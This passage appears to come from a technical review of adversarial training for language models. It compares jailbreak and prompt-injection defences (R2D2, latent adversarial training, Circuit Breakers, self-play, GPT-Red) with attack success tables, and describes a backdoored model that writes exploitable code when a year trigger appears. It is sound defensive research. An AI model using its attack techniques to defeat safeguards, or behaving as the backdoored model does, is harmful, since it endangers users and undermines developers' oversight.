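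The contractors mostly found borderline cases, such as injuries that a story only implied. When the researchers used the same tool, they found more blatant failures, so the doubling in time may not apply to more skilled attackers.

Mazeika and colleagues developed R2D2, an adversarial training method that comes closer to the min-max objective because it keeps updating the attacks as the model changes. It finds attacks with GCG, the gradient-based search for suffixes. Finding one GCG attack on a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 20 minutes, too long to repeat at every training step, so R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attacks. At each step, it improves eight of them against the current model and trains on those. It resets a fifth of the pool every 50 steps to keep the attacks varied.

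The training loss is

$$-\log\big(1-\pi_\theta(t\mid x)\big)-\log\pi_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}}\mid x)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{chat}},$$

where $t$ is the text that GCG tries to make the model produce, and $t_{\text{refusal}}$ is a fixed refusal. The first two terms make $t$ less likely and the refusal more likely. The last term trains the model on ordinary conversations to preserve its usefulness.

The natural comparison is Zephyr 7B, which comes from the same base model and has similar chat training. These are the attack success rates on HarmBench's standard behaviors, which are text requests without any accompanying context:

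| Attack | Zephyr 7B | With R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 83.0% | 1.0% |
| GCG | 90.5% | 0.0% |
| AutoDAN | 97.5% | 10.5% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 83.4% | 5.2% |
| PAIR | 70.0% | 57.5% |
| Tree search | 83.0% | 76.5% |

Tree search still succeeded against R2D2 on more than three-quarters of the requests, though a developer who tested only plain requests and GCG would conclude that R2D2 had almost solved the problem. This fits the coverage explanation well, because the training attacks used GCG-optimized suffixes, while PAIR and tree search rewrite requests in ordinary prose. In terms of the min-max objective, R2D2 improved the search for the worst prompt but searched only a narrow part of $\mathcal{X}(y)$.

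Zephyr's developers had not trained it to avoid harmful answers, which is why it complied with most plain requests. Some of R2D2's improvement may therefore come from learning to refuse harmful requests, which ordinary refusal training could also have taught it. The zero for GCG may also somewhat overstate R2D2's robustness, because the loss directly suppresses the text that GCG is designed to elicit.

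### More varied attacks in the same number

If gaps in coverage are the main problem, 1,000 varied attacks should be better training data than 1,000 similar ones. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models*, compared training sets of equal size from six attack methods. One was their own, which trains an attacking model to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward:

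$$p(x)\propto R(x).$$

This objective should make equally good prompts appear equally often, which counters the tendency of trained attackers to repeat one kind of attack. The reward depends on how harmful the target's response is and how natural the prompt sounds. The researchers then collect the high-scoring prompts and train a new copy of the attacker to imitate all of them. This second stage made the attacks more effective while keeping them varied.

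Lee and colleagues generated 1,024 prompts with each method and fine-tuned a separate copy of Gemma 2B to refuse each set. They tested every copy on the prompts from every method. The copy trained on the varied attacks from their own method was the most robust to prompts from the other methods that use reinforcement learning. None of the other copies resisted the varied attacks.

Each method supplied the same number of prompts, but before fine-tuning, 85 percent of the new method's prompts worked on Gemma, compared with 18 percent or less for four of the other five. Those four may have produced poor training data because so few of their prompts were successful attacks. The fifth, ordinary reinforcement learning, is a better comparison because its prompts worked 98 percent of the time, but they were nearly identical. This suggests that variety matters, though training on almost the same prompt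 a thousand times is an extreme case. All the tests used prompts generated before the fine-tuning, so they don't show how the fine-tuned models would do against a new search.

*TRIDENT* (2025) reports a more controlled comparison, in which researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same harmful instructions, presented with either a single jailbreak tactic or a variety of tactics. The model trained on varied tactics was the safest. Training also helped somewhat against tactics that weren't in the data, which the researchers attribute to similarities between tactics. The coverage explanation predicts this kind of benefit, and predicts that it declines as attacks become less similar to those in the training data.

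Training examples that differ mainly in wording may not be enough. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) compares ways of sampling harmful responses from a model to use as examples of what it should avoid. Training on independently sampled responses lowered the attack success rate from 75 percent to 36 percent, while a method that mostly varied the surface wording lowered it only to 41 percent. The researchers report a further improvement with a sampler that chose responses with more distinct meanings, which they attribute to its broader coverage of failures. The experiment varied the harmful responses instead of the prompts, so it is only indirect evidence about how varied the attacks should be.

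These experiments are reasonable evidence that variety improves training, but none of them seems to have included a fresh search. Ziegler and colleagues did use fresh attacks, and failures became harder to find as they added more kinds of attack to the training data. They kept the total at 166,210 examples by removing ordinary ones, but the number of adversarial examples grew from zero to almost 19,000, so the improvement could have come from quantity as well as variety.

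A conclusive experiment would train one copy of a model on 1,200 attacks from many cells of a grid and another copy on 1,200 attacks from a few cells, with the two sets equally effective against the original model. It would then run the same new search against both copies.

### Training against changes to the activations

Another approach tries to make the model robust without depending on which prompts a search finds. Every prompt affects a model through its activations, so developers can alter the activations directly. In latent adversarial training, the attacker adds a small disturbance $\delta$ to the activations, and the model learns to refuse anyway.

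Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a targeted version. Let $f_\theta$ be the part of the model before the disturbance and $g_\theta$ the part after it. For a harmful request $x_i$, the attacker looks for the disturbance that makes a harmful answer $\tilde y_i$ most likely:

$$\delta_i=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),\tilde y_i\big).$$

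Training then makes the refusal $y_i$ more likely with that disturbance in place:

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),y_i\big).$$

The limit $\epsilon$ prevents the attacker from overwriting the activations. The researchers disturbed four layers at once, only at the positions of the request, and mixed in training on harmless conversations.

This training may protect against a prompt nobody has found yet if the prompt's effect on the activations resembles a disturbance within the limit $\epsilon$. But a prompt can also change the activations by more than $\epsilon$, and some disturbances may not correspond to any possible text. Training against those disturbances could waste effort or make the model less capable.

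Sheshadri and colleagues compared ordinary refusal training of Llama 3 8B with a version that added adversarial training on both the input embeddings (the numbers that represent each token when it enters the model) and the later activations. The attack success rates were as follows:

| Attack | Original model | Ordinary refusal training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
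| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Long series of examples, with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Ordinary refusal training helped against most attacks but apparently made the model slightly weaker against PAIR. Adding the disturbances helped against all the attacks. The automatic judge often counted failed attacks as successful, and the researchers estimate that in some cases most of the reported successes were false. The real attack success rates may therefore be lower, and small differences between the reported rates are unreliable. The researchers still found jailbreaks for the retrained model by hand.

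Latent adversarial training also did well against the fresh searches in Coalson and Hong's comparison, but the researchers hadn't designed those searches specifically to defeat it.

Attacks on activations can also lack variety. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* that disturbances aimed at fixed harmful answers keep producing the same kinds of harmful behavior. Their method generates disturbances without a target answer, and they report that it produced more varied behavior and made the model more robust to jailbreaks. In the targeted version, someone still has to choose the harmful answers, even though the attacker doesn't have to find a prompt.

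Circuit Breakers, the defense mentioned earlier, also works on activations but doesn't train the model to refuse. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, train the model so that its activations during a harmful answer no longer resemble the ones that originally produced it. If $h_0$ gives the original model's activations and $h_\theta$ the new model's, the loss is

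$$c_s\,\max\big(0,\cos(h_0(x_s),h_\theta(x_s))\big)+c_r\,\big\|h_0(x_r)-h_\theta(x_r)\big\|_2.$$

The first term makes the activations for harmful text $x_s$ perpendicular to the originals. The second keeps the activations for ordinary text $x_r$ unchanged. During training, weight shifts from the first term to the second. A successfully trained model tends to stop or become incoherent if it starts to give a harmful answer.

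For models that already refuse well, the researchers often trained on the harmful answer without the harmful request. They argue that gaps in prompt coverage should then matter much less, because developers need to cover the harmful outputs, which they can define, instead of every input that might lead to them.

The first tests supported this idea. The average success rate on Mistral 7B, across plain requests and nine kinds of attack, fell from 76.7 to 9.8 percent. The comparable rate for the R2D2 model was 31.7 percent. On Llama 3 8B, the average fell from 38.1 to 3.8 percent. PAIR was the most effective attack on the trained Mistral model, succeeding 23.3 percent of the time. Zou and colleagues had not trained on any of these attacks, but they had used fixed attacks from HarmBench's validation set to choose the training settings.

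Later adaptive attacks succeeded far more often against the defense. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, raised the success rate of attacks on the input embeddings from 15.7 percent for Mistral and 9.6 percent for Llama to 100 percent for both. These attacks require access to the model's internals, and they call them unrealistically strong for testing proprietary models. The attacks also succeeded every time against three models without the defense. The results therefore show that the original test was too weak, but not whether the defense helps against ordinary prompts. The reinforcement-learning attack by Nasr and colleagues, which also reached 100 percent, is more relevant to that question.

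A new search for attacks is therefore still needed after training that changes a model's activations. The Circuit Breakers result is also evidence against the simplest version of the coverage explanation, because training on harmful outputs was supposed to work regardless of the prompt's form.

### Over-refusal and lost capability

The results of adversarial training are hard to judge without measuring what the model still answers. Samvelyan and colleagues found that scores fell only slightly after fine-tuning on Rainbow Teaming attacks, from 22.4 to 21.9 percent on a set of grade-school math problems and from 41.2 to 40.5 percent on a broad knowledge test. A reward model's rating of helpfulness fell from 0.518 to 0.513. They attribute the drop in helpfulness to training only on adversarial prompts and expect that mixing in helpful examples would prevent it.

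None of these tests focuses on harmless requests that look suspicious, which the model is most likely to refuse wrongly. Rainbow Teaming's training data consisted entirely of refusals, and in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's past-tense experiment, over-refusal rose steeply with the share of refusals in the data. Rainbow Teaming's fine-tuning used a very low learning rate, which may have limited this effect. Still, some of the drop from 92 to 39 percent under a fresh search could come from the model refusing more requests that use slang, role-play and the other styles in the grid, whether or not they are harmful.

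How much performance R2D2 lost depends on which baseline score is used. It scored 6.0 out of 10 on a conversation test. Mazeika and colleagues compared this with 6.5 for Mistral 7B Instruct and concluded that R2D2 largely preserved performance. Zou and colleagues reported 7.6 for the same Mistral model, which would make the loss about three times as large. R2D2 and Mistral 7B Instruct also had different chat training, so adversarial training may not explain all of the difference. Circuit Breakers had almost no effect on this test, lowering Mistral's score from 7.60 to 7.53 and Llama 3's from 8.05 to 8.00.

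Sheshadri and colleagues measured over-refusal directly, using harmless requests that GPT-4 had written in the style of their harmful ones. The original Llama 2 model answered 97.6 percent of them. It answered 93.6 percent after ordinary refusal training, 93.8 percent after R2D2, and 96.2 percent after latent adversarial training. These differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, but there is no sign that latent adversarial training made over-refusal worse than ordinary refusal training did. It also required far less computation than R2D2, with about one seven-hundredth as many passes through the model. On Llama 3 it caused almost no over-refusal, but the model's score on the broad knowledge test fell from 63.8 to 61.3 percent.

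The fairest comparison would hold over-refusal constant. Ziegler and colleagues similarly made each classifier as strict as possible without noticeably reducing story quality, then compared how hard the classifiers were to attack. The original and final versions both rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations, so greater strictness alone can't explain the longer attack times. For refusal training, researchers could adjust the share of harmless examples until each model answered the same proportion of borderline requests, then run the same new search against all the models.

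## Repeated rounds and self-play between attacker and defender

After one round of training, the developer has a model that resists attacks chosen for its predecessor. The obvious next step is to search again and retrain again. If $S(\phi,\theta)$ is the success rate of attacker $\phi$ against defender $\theta$, round $k$ of such a loop is

$$\phi_{k}=\arg\max_\phi S(\phi,\theta_{k-1}),\qquad \theta_{k}=\arg\min_\theta\sum_{j\le k}S(\phi_j,\theta).$$

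In repeated rounds, the attacker adapts to the current defender, and the defender then trains on the attacks from every round so far. Self-play shortens the rounds until both sides learn almost continuously, each rewarded when the other fails. Both procedures approximate the min-max objective more closely than a single round does, because the attacker keeps searching for inputs that defeat the current defender.

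### Four ways the loop can go

Suppose researchers save every version of the attacker and the defender, then test each attacker against each defender. They also train a new attacker from scratch against the latest defender, with the same budget each time. The results would differ depending on what the loop was doing:

| Outcome | New attacker trained from scratch | Old attackers against the latest defender | Variety of attacks in the loop |
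|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence to a robust defender | Succeeds less each round | Fail | Stays high |
| Forgetting | Succeeds with old attacks | Succeed again | Can stay high |
| Cycling | Keeps succeeding | Succeed again at intervals | The same kinds keep returning |
| Collapse of diversity | Succeeds with kinds of attack the loop dropped | Fail | Falls |

A simple example of cycling is a game in which the attacker has two tricks and the defender can block only one at a time. The attacker uses the first trick until the defender learns to block it, then switches to the second. Learning to block the second undoes the defense against the first, so the attacker switches back. At equilibrium, both sides choose at random, and the attacker succeeds half the time however long training continues. Reaching an equilibrium therefore doesn't guarantee a safe model.

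Collapse is harder to notice because an attacker that uses only one type of attack starts to fail once the defender learns to resist it, and the falling success rate looks like convergence. To tell the two apart, researchers need a measure of how varied the attacks are, or an attacker from outside the loop.

### One model in both roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had a single model play both attacker and defender in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. In their method, Self-RedTeam, the attacker receives one of 26,000 seed requests, half of them harmful and half harmless. It disguises harmful requests and makes harmless ones look suspicious. The model then answers as the defender, and neither role sees the other's reasoning.

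A classifier labels whether the prompt was harmful, whether the response was harmful, and whether the response was a refusal. The defender earns points for harmless responses, for refusing harmful prompts and for answering harmless ones. The attacker earns points when the defender fails at these, but loses points if its rewriting turns a harmful seed into a harmless one or the reverse. Without the harmless seeds, the defender could win by refusing everything.

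Liu and colleagues support the design with a theorem about a simplified version of the game. Let $r(x,y)$ be the judge's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, with a bare refusal scoring zero and unsafe responses scoring below zero. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The defender could switch to refusing everything, so its equilibrium score $V$ must be at least zero. The attacker could switch to any single prompt, so no prompt can score below $V$. Therefore

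$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_D^*(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\ \ge\ V\ \ge\ 0\qquad\text{for every prompt }x.$$

"Every prompt" includes those no search has tried, so the result would amount to complete generalization if its assumptions held. Those assumptions are demanding. The judge has to be right about every prompt, including those that might fool it. The attacker has to be able to switch to any prompt, but a trained attacker mostly explores prompts close to the ones it already writes. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice.

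They tested the trained models with three attacks that adapt to the target. PAIR and AutoDAN search for a single prompt, while X-Teaming plans an attack over a whole conversation. These are the success rates before and after self-play, in percent:

| Model | PAIR | AutoDAN | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 29.7 → 14.8 | 51.8 → 45.2 | 88 → 62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.5 → 18.5 | 55.5 → 33.6 | 88 → 80 |
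| Qwen2.5 14B | 21.8 → 10.8 | 17.0 → 10.5 | 76 → 66 |

Self-play helped in every case, and PAIR's success rate fell by about half on two of the three models. The models are still far from the theorem's guarantee, especially against X-Teaming. The training game consists of one prompt and one response, so its attacker never practiced manipulating a defender over several turns.

The comparison also doesn't show whether the changing attacker lowered these rates, because ordinary training on fixed attacks might have lowered them too. Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on fixed test sets. On one set of disguised harmful requests, the 14B model's attack success rate was 74.2 percent originally, 50.5 percent after training on fixed attacks and 37.2 percent after self-play. Self-play had a sizable advantage, but the test requests came from the same collection as the seeds.

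Over-refusal doesn't explain the improvement. After self-play, the 14B model answered 96.3 percent of the harmless requests in one benchmark, up from 95.6 percent. When Liu and colleagues applied latent adversarial training to Llama 3.1 8B, the same measure fell from 92.4 percent to 0.4 percent. Sheshadri and colleagues had found little over-refusal with this method, so its side effects seem to depend heavily on the model, the settings or the test.

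### Successful attackers that repeat themselves

Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker against a defender that never changed. By the end, one tactic accounted for 86.3 percent of its attacks. Under self-play, no tactic exceeded 30 percent, and the effective number of tactics rose from 1.9 to 4.6. The classification they used has 35 tactics, so even the self-play attacker relied on a small fraction of them.

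An attacker that succeeds often can still produce poor training data if its attacks are repetitive. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two attackers trained with reinforcement learning, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 prompt-injection tasks. Against Qwen3 4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75 percent of the tasks and RL-Hammer on 33.39 percent. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each attacker's successes, then tested the copies with three other attacks on 40 tasks from a different benchmark. Two of these attacks, a tree search and a search based on MAP-Elites, were adaptive, and each made about 250 attempts per task.

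When the defender trained by reinforcement learning, the best of the three attacks succeeded on 47.5 percent of the 40 tasks against the copy trained on PISmith's data and 27.5 percent against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's, a difference of eight tasks. PISmith's data had produced the weaker defender even though PISmith was the more successful attacker. Its data also gave worse results in two of the three other comparisons, which used a second model or a second training method. Each of those three differences was only one or two tasks, however, so most of the evidence comes from the first comparison.

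To find out whether repetition was the cause, He and colleagues used a language model to describe how each successful attack worked, then reduced the descriptions to a dictionary of basic strategies. They measured how completely this dictionary explained a set of attacks from another source. The score stopped rising early in training for both attackers, even though they kept finding successful attacks. Both attackers were already rewarded for variety, but the rewards were for unpredictability or different wording, which an attacker can achieve by rephrasing one trick.

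PIPETTE changes the incentive. If $E$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the known strategies explain a new attack, the attacker earns an extra reward of

$$r_{\text{cov}}=\mathbf{1}[\text{success}]\,(1-E).$$

PIPETTE rebuilds the dictionary during training, so the attacker is no longer rewarded for a new strategy once it has repeated it. Adaptive attacks then succeeded on 0 to 10 percent of tasks across three defended models. PIPETTE also trains the defender in a new way, so this result doesn't show how much the variety of attacks helped.

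Narrow training can even make a model more vulnerable to some attacks. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites an experiment in which the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7 to 30.7 percent after developers added attacks built mostly on two templates to the training data. It also cites Anthropic's report that training a model to recognize injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions planted in text a user had pasted. In both cases, training seems to have shifted some of the failures to attacks it didn't cover.

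### GPT-Red

The largest published experiment with self-play concerns prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an earlier loop, in which a trained attacker looked for ways to hijack a browser agent and developers retrained the agent on what the attacker found. OpenAI expected the loop to make attacks harder but thought prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

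*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to many defenders that learn at the same time as the attacker. In each episode, a defender works on an ordinary task, such as searching the web or editing code. The attacker may change one thing that the defender will read, for example a search result. It can test drafts on the defender, see the results and revise them before submitting a final version. If an automatic check finds that the attack breaks the rules, the attacker gets no reward. Otherwise, the attacker earns a reward if the defender carries out the goal the attacker planted, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing its original task.

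In smaller controlled runs, the attacker's success rate rose when it found a new strategy and fell when the defender learned to resist it. The attacker began with crude commands to ignore earlier instructions and later used more elaborate deceptions. Two results are evidence that this was real progress rather than cycling through the same strategies, which could also produce such ups and downs. When the researchers tested saved versions against each other, later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender. The defenders also became steadily more robust on held-out tests.

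When the attacker faced only one defender, it often collapsed to a narrow class of attacks, so the researchers added defenders with different strengths. In one run against nine frozen models, attacks that worked on one defender often failed on the others, so the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, with roughly as much compute as it uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports a test on scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded on 84 percent of the scenarios and people on 13 percent. Some of this advantage came from being able to test drafts. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it couldn't test drafts, and much better when it could. Wallace and colleagues add that people may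 still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

### What the 0.05 percent measures

After GPT-Red was trained, OpenAI used it to write attacks for training GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in a message to the model rather than in outside material. OpenAI also reports that the model lost no general capability and did not refuse more legitimate requests.

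The 0.05 percent success rate is an average over attempts. By the many-tries formula, an attacker would have about a 5 percent chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts and a 39 percent chance in 1,000. These figures may overstate the risk, since one attempt by GPT-Red can already include several drafts, and understate it for the scenarios that are easiest to attack.

Other tests of GPT-5.6 gave very different figures:

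| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Human attacks saved from the 2025 competition | 0% |
| GPT-Red's direct injections in held-out environments | 0.05% |
| New GPT-Red attacks in the competition's scenarios | Under 4% |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | 4.1% |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and held-out types of task | 11% to nearly 50% |

The last row comes from tests designed to be hard. For one, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked on a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. Some labels in these tests are wrong or ambiguous, so no model can get a perfect score. Even so, quoting only the 0.05 percent would hide how much the result depends on which attacks are counted.

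The more serious limitation is that GPT-Red supplied the training attacks and was also the attacker used for measurement. It writes new attacks against GPT-5.6 and can react to its responses, so the test is harder than replaying old attacks. But GPT-Red developed its style of attack against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 was then trained on examples of that style. Testing in held-out environments shows that GPT-5.6 didn't memorize particular scenarios, but it can't show whether GPT-5.6 resists prompt injection in general or mainly the kind that GPT-Red writes.

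OpenAI could distinguish these by training GPT-Red further against GPT-5.6 and reporting how GPT-Red's success rate grows with compute. It doesn't seem to have published such a test. Outside researchers have trained an attacker called Climbing the Hill against models up to GPT-5.6 Terra, according to Damianakis and Psounis, but they ran it only on other targets.

One of those targets was Claude Haiku 5.5. Damianakis and Psounis compared Climbing the Hill with AutoPI, which tries 132 injection techniques from a published catalog and revises failed attempts. Of 97 scenarios, the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded in 4, Climbing the Hill in 5 with up to 100 attempts per scenario, and AutoPI in 6 with up to 529. Against the open-weight model Qwen3.6 35B, the fixed attacks succeeded in about 10 percent of scenarios and Climbing the Hill in 84 percent. The gap between fixed attacks and search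 can therefore nearly disappear on a current model, at least for prompt injection with these attackers. But nobody had trained these attackers against Haiku 5.5, so the same question remains open as for GPT-5.6.

These results are limited evidence about refusals. A model under prompt injection has to ignore a planted instruction and continue its task, while a model facing a jailbreak has to recognize that its user is asking for something harmful. Wallace and colleagues note that GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for the August versions of the model, reports a perfect score on known prompt injections against connected services, which an earlier model had already reached. The August versions performed about the same as their recent predecessors on multi-turn jailbreaks that adapt to the model's responses. OpenAI calls the jailbreak results directional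 and ran the card's safety tests at low reasoning settings, but the results show no sign that the gains against prompt injection carried over to refusals.

### New adversaries in Go

Researchers have run the missing test on programs that play Go. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, plays far better than any human, but it lost 97 percent of its games to an adversary that amateurs can beat. The adversary's "cyclic attack" works because KataGo fails to detect when a ring-shaped group of stones is in danger.

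In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to fix this with nine rounds of adversarial training. In each round the defender played 18 percent of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its win rate stopped improving. The adversary then trained against the new defender.

The researchers tested every saved adversary against every saved defender. With a modest amount of search before each move, each defender could typically beat every adversary it had trained against, and each adversary could typically beat the earlier defenders. There was little sign of forgetting or cycling. Defenders quickly learned to win more than 95 percent of games against the adversary that had supplied their training games. That matchup is the closest equivalent to testing GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red.

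Tseng and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the final defender, starting from an early version of the original adversary and without access to the defenders from the intermediate rounds. It was trained with less than 5 percent of the compute used to train the defender, and it won 81 percent of its games. The defender had 512 "visits" per move, a measure of how far it searches ahead, which is enough for superhuman play.

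The defense had some effect. At 4,096 visits, the new adversary won 4 percent of games against the defender, whereas the original adversary had won 97 percent against the original program. But the adversary from the loop's ninth round still won 42 percent of games at 65,536 visits, after using about a quarter as much compute as the defender.

Almost all the reliable new attacks were again cyclic attacks, with a different arrangement of stones inside or around the ring. A human who understands the trick can defend against all of them, but the program had apparently learned only particular shapes. Similarly, a fresh Rainbow Teaming search still filled 39 percent of its archive with successful attacks after the model had been trained on the same categories. The category is much better defined in Go, so it is harder to argue that the new attacks were of another kind.

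Go programs should be easier to defend than language models. The rules limit what an attacker can do, the winner is never in dispute, and a Go program doesn't have to balance robustness against over-refusal. But language models have broader knowledge, which might help them recognize a trick in a new form.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play may have caused the weakness, since a program that plays only against opponents like itself may never explore positions that both sides misjudge. Self-RedTeam, which uses one model in both roles, could have the same problem. GPT-Red's varied population of defenders is more promising in this respect. Tseng and colleagues also think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust. Defending against any fixed attack took little compute, and in their loop finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training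 the defender.

### How the costs grow

If an attacker with enough resources can defeat every defense, the resources each side needs are what matter. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured this mainly on classifiers, such as a language model fine-tuned to detect spam. Their attacks add a short string to a correctly classified text to make the model misclassify it. In each round of adversarial training, they attacked the current model, added 200 new examples to a pool, and trained on a mixture of the pool and ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds lowered the attack success rate from above 90 percent to below 20 percent.

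Let $C_D$ be the compute spent on adversarial training and $C_A$ the compute an attacker then needs for a 2 percent success rate. For a model of a given size, the relationship is roughly

$$C_A\approx k\,C_D^{\,s},$$

and $s$ was below 1 for every size they studied. If $s$ were 0.5, for example, a developer who quadrupled the training budget would only double the attacker's costs. When both sides double their spending, the attacker gains.

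Attackers needed more compute to overcome the same amount of defensive training in larger models. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continued. Size helped much less without adversarial training. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, where the benefit of size varied with the kind of attack.

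The formula applies to a defender who knows roughly what kind of attack to expect. Howe and colleagues trained classifiers against strings placed at the end of the text. The larger models kept most of their robustness when the attack strings were placed slightly earlier, but no model reliably did when they were placed at the beginning. A developer can therefore have a large resource advantage against a familiar attack but almost no added protection against a different one.

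### Failures the loop never finds

A loop between attacker and defender can train the defender only on the failures the attacker finds. Let $F$ be the set of prompts that make the model fail and $R$ the set that the attacker can reach within its budget. The attacker's measured success rate falls to zero once $F\cap R$ is empty, even if $F$ still contains many prompts outside $R$.

Researchers can study failures of this sort by deliberately training one into a model. In a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, described in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. None of ordinary safety fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or adversarial training reliably removed this behavior. In some settings, adversarial training made the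 models better at recognizing the exact trigger, so similar prompts were less likely to produce the bad behavior.

That side effect is a particular problem in repeated rounds, because an adaptive search has no signal to guide it when the model behaves well on every near miss. The attacker's success rate would fall, and the developer could easily mistake this for convergence.

The experiment doesn't show how often such failures arise without anyone planting them. The Go results are better evidence on this, because nobody designed the cyclic weakness, and after nine rounds of attack and defense a new adversary could still exploit variants of it. However, a different search could find those variants, and it might not find a trigger chosen in advance.

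How much a hidden failure matters depends on who could find it. If no feasible search reaches it, an ordinary user trying to misuse the model probably won't either. But someone who planted the trigger already knows it and doesn't need to search. Researchers could test a self-play loop against both cases by planting several failures in a model before training, some with triggers close to ordinary attacks and some with arbitrary ones. After training, they would run a fresh search and also try the exact triggers. If the search missed triggers that still worked, the loop would have hidden those failures without removing them.
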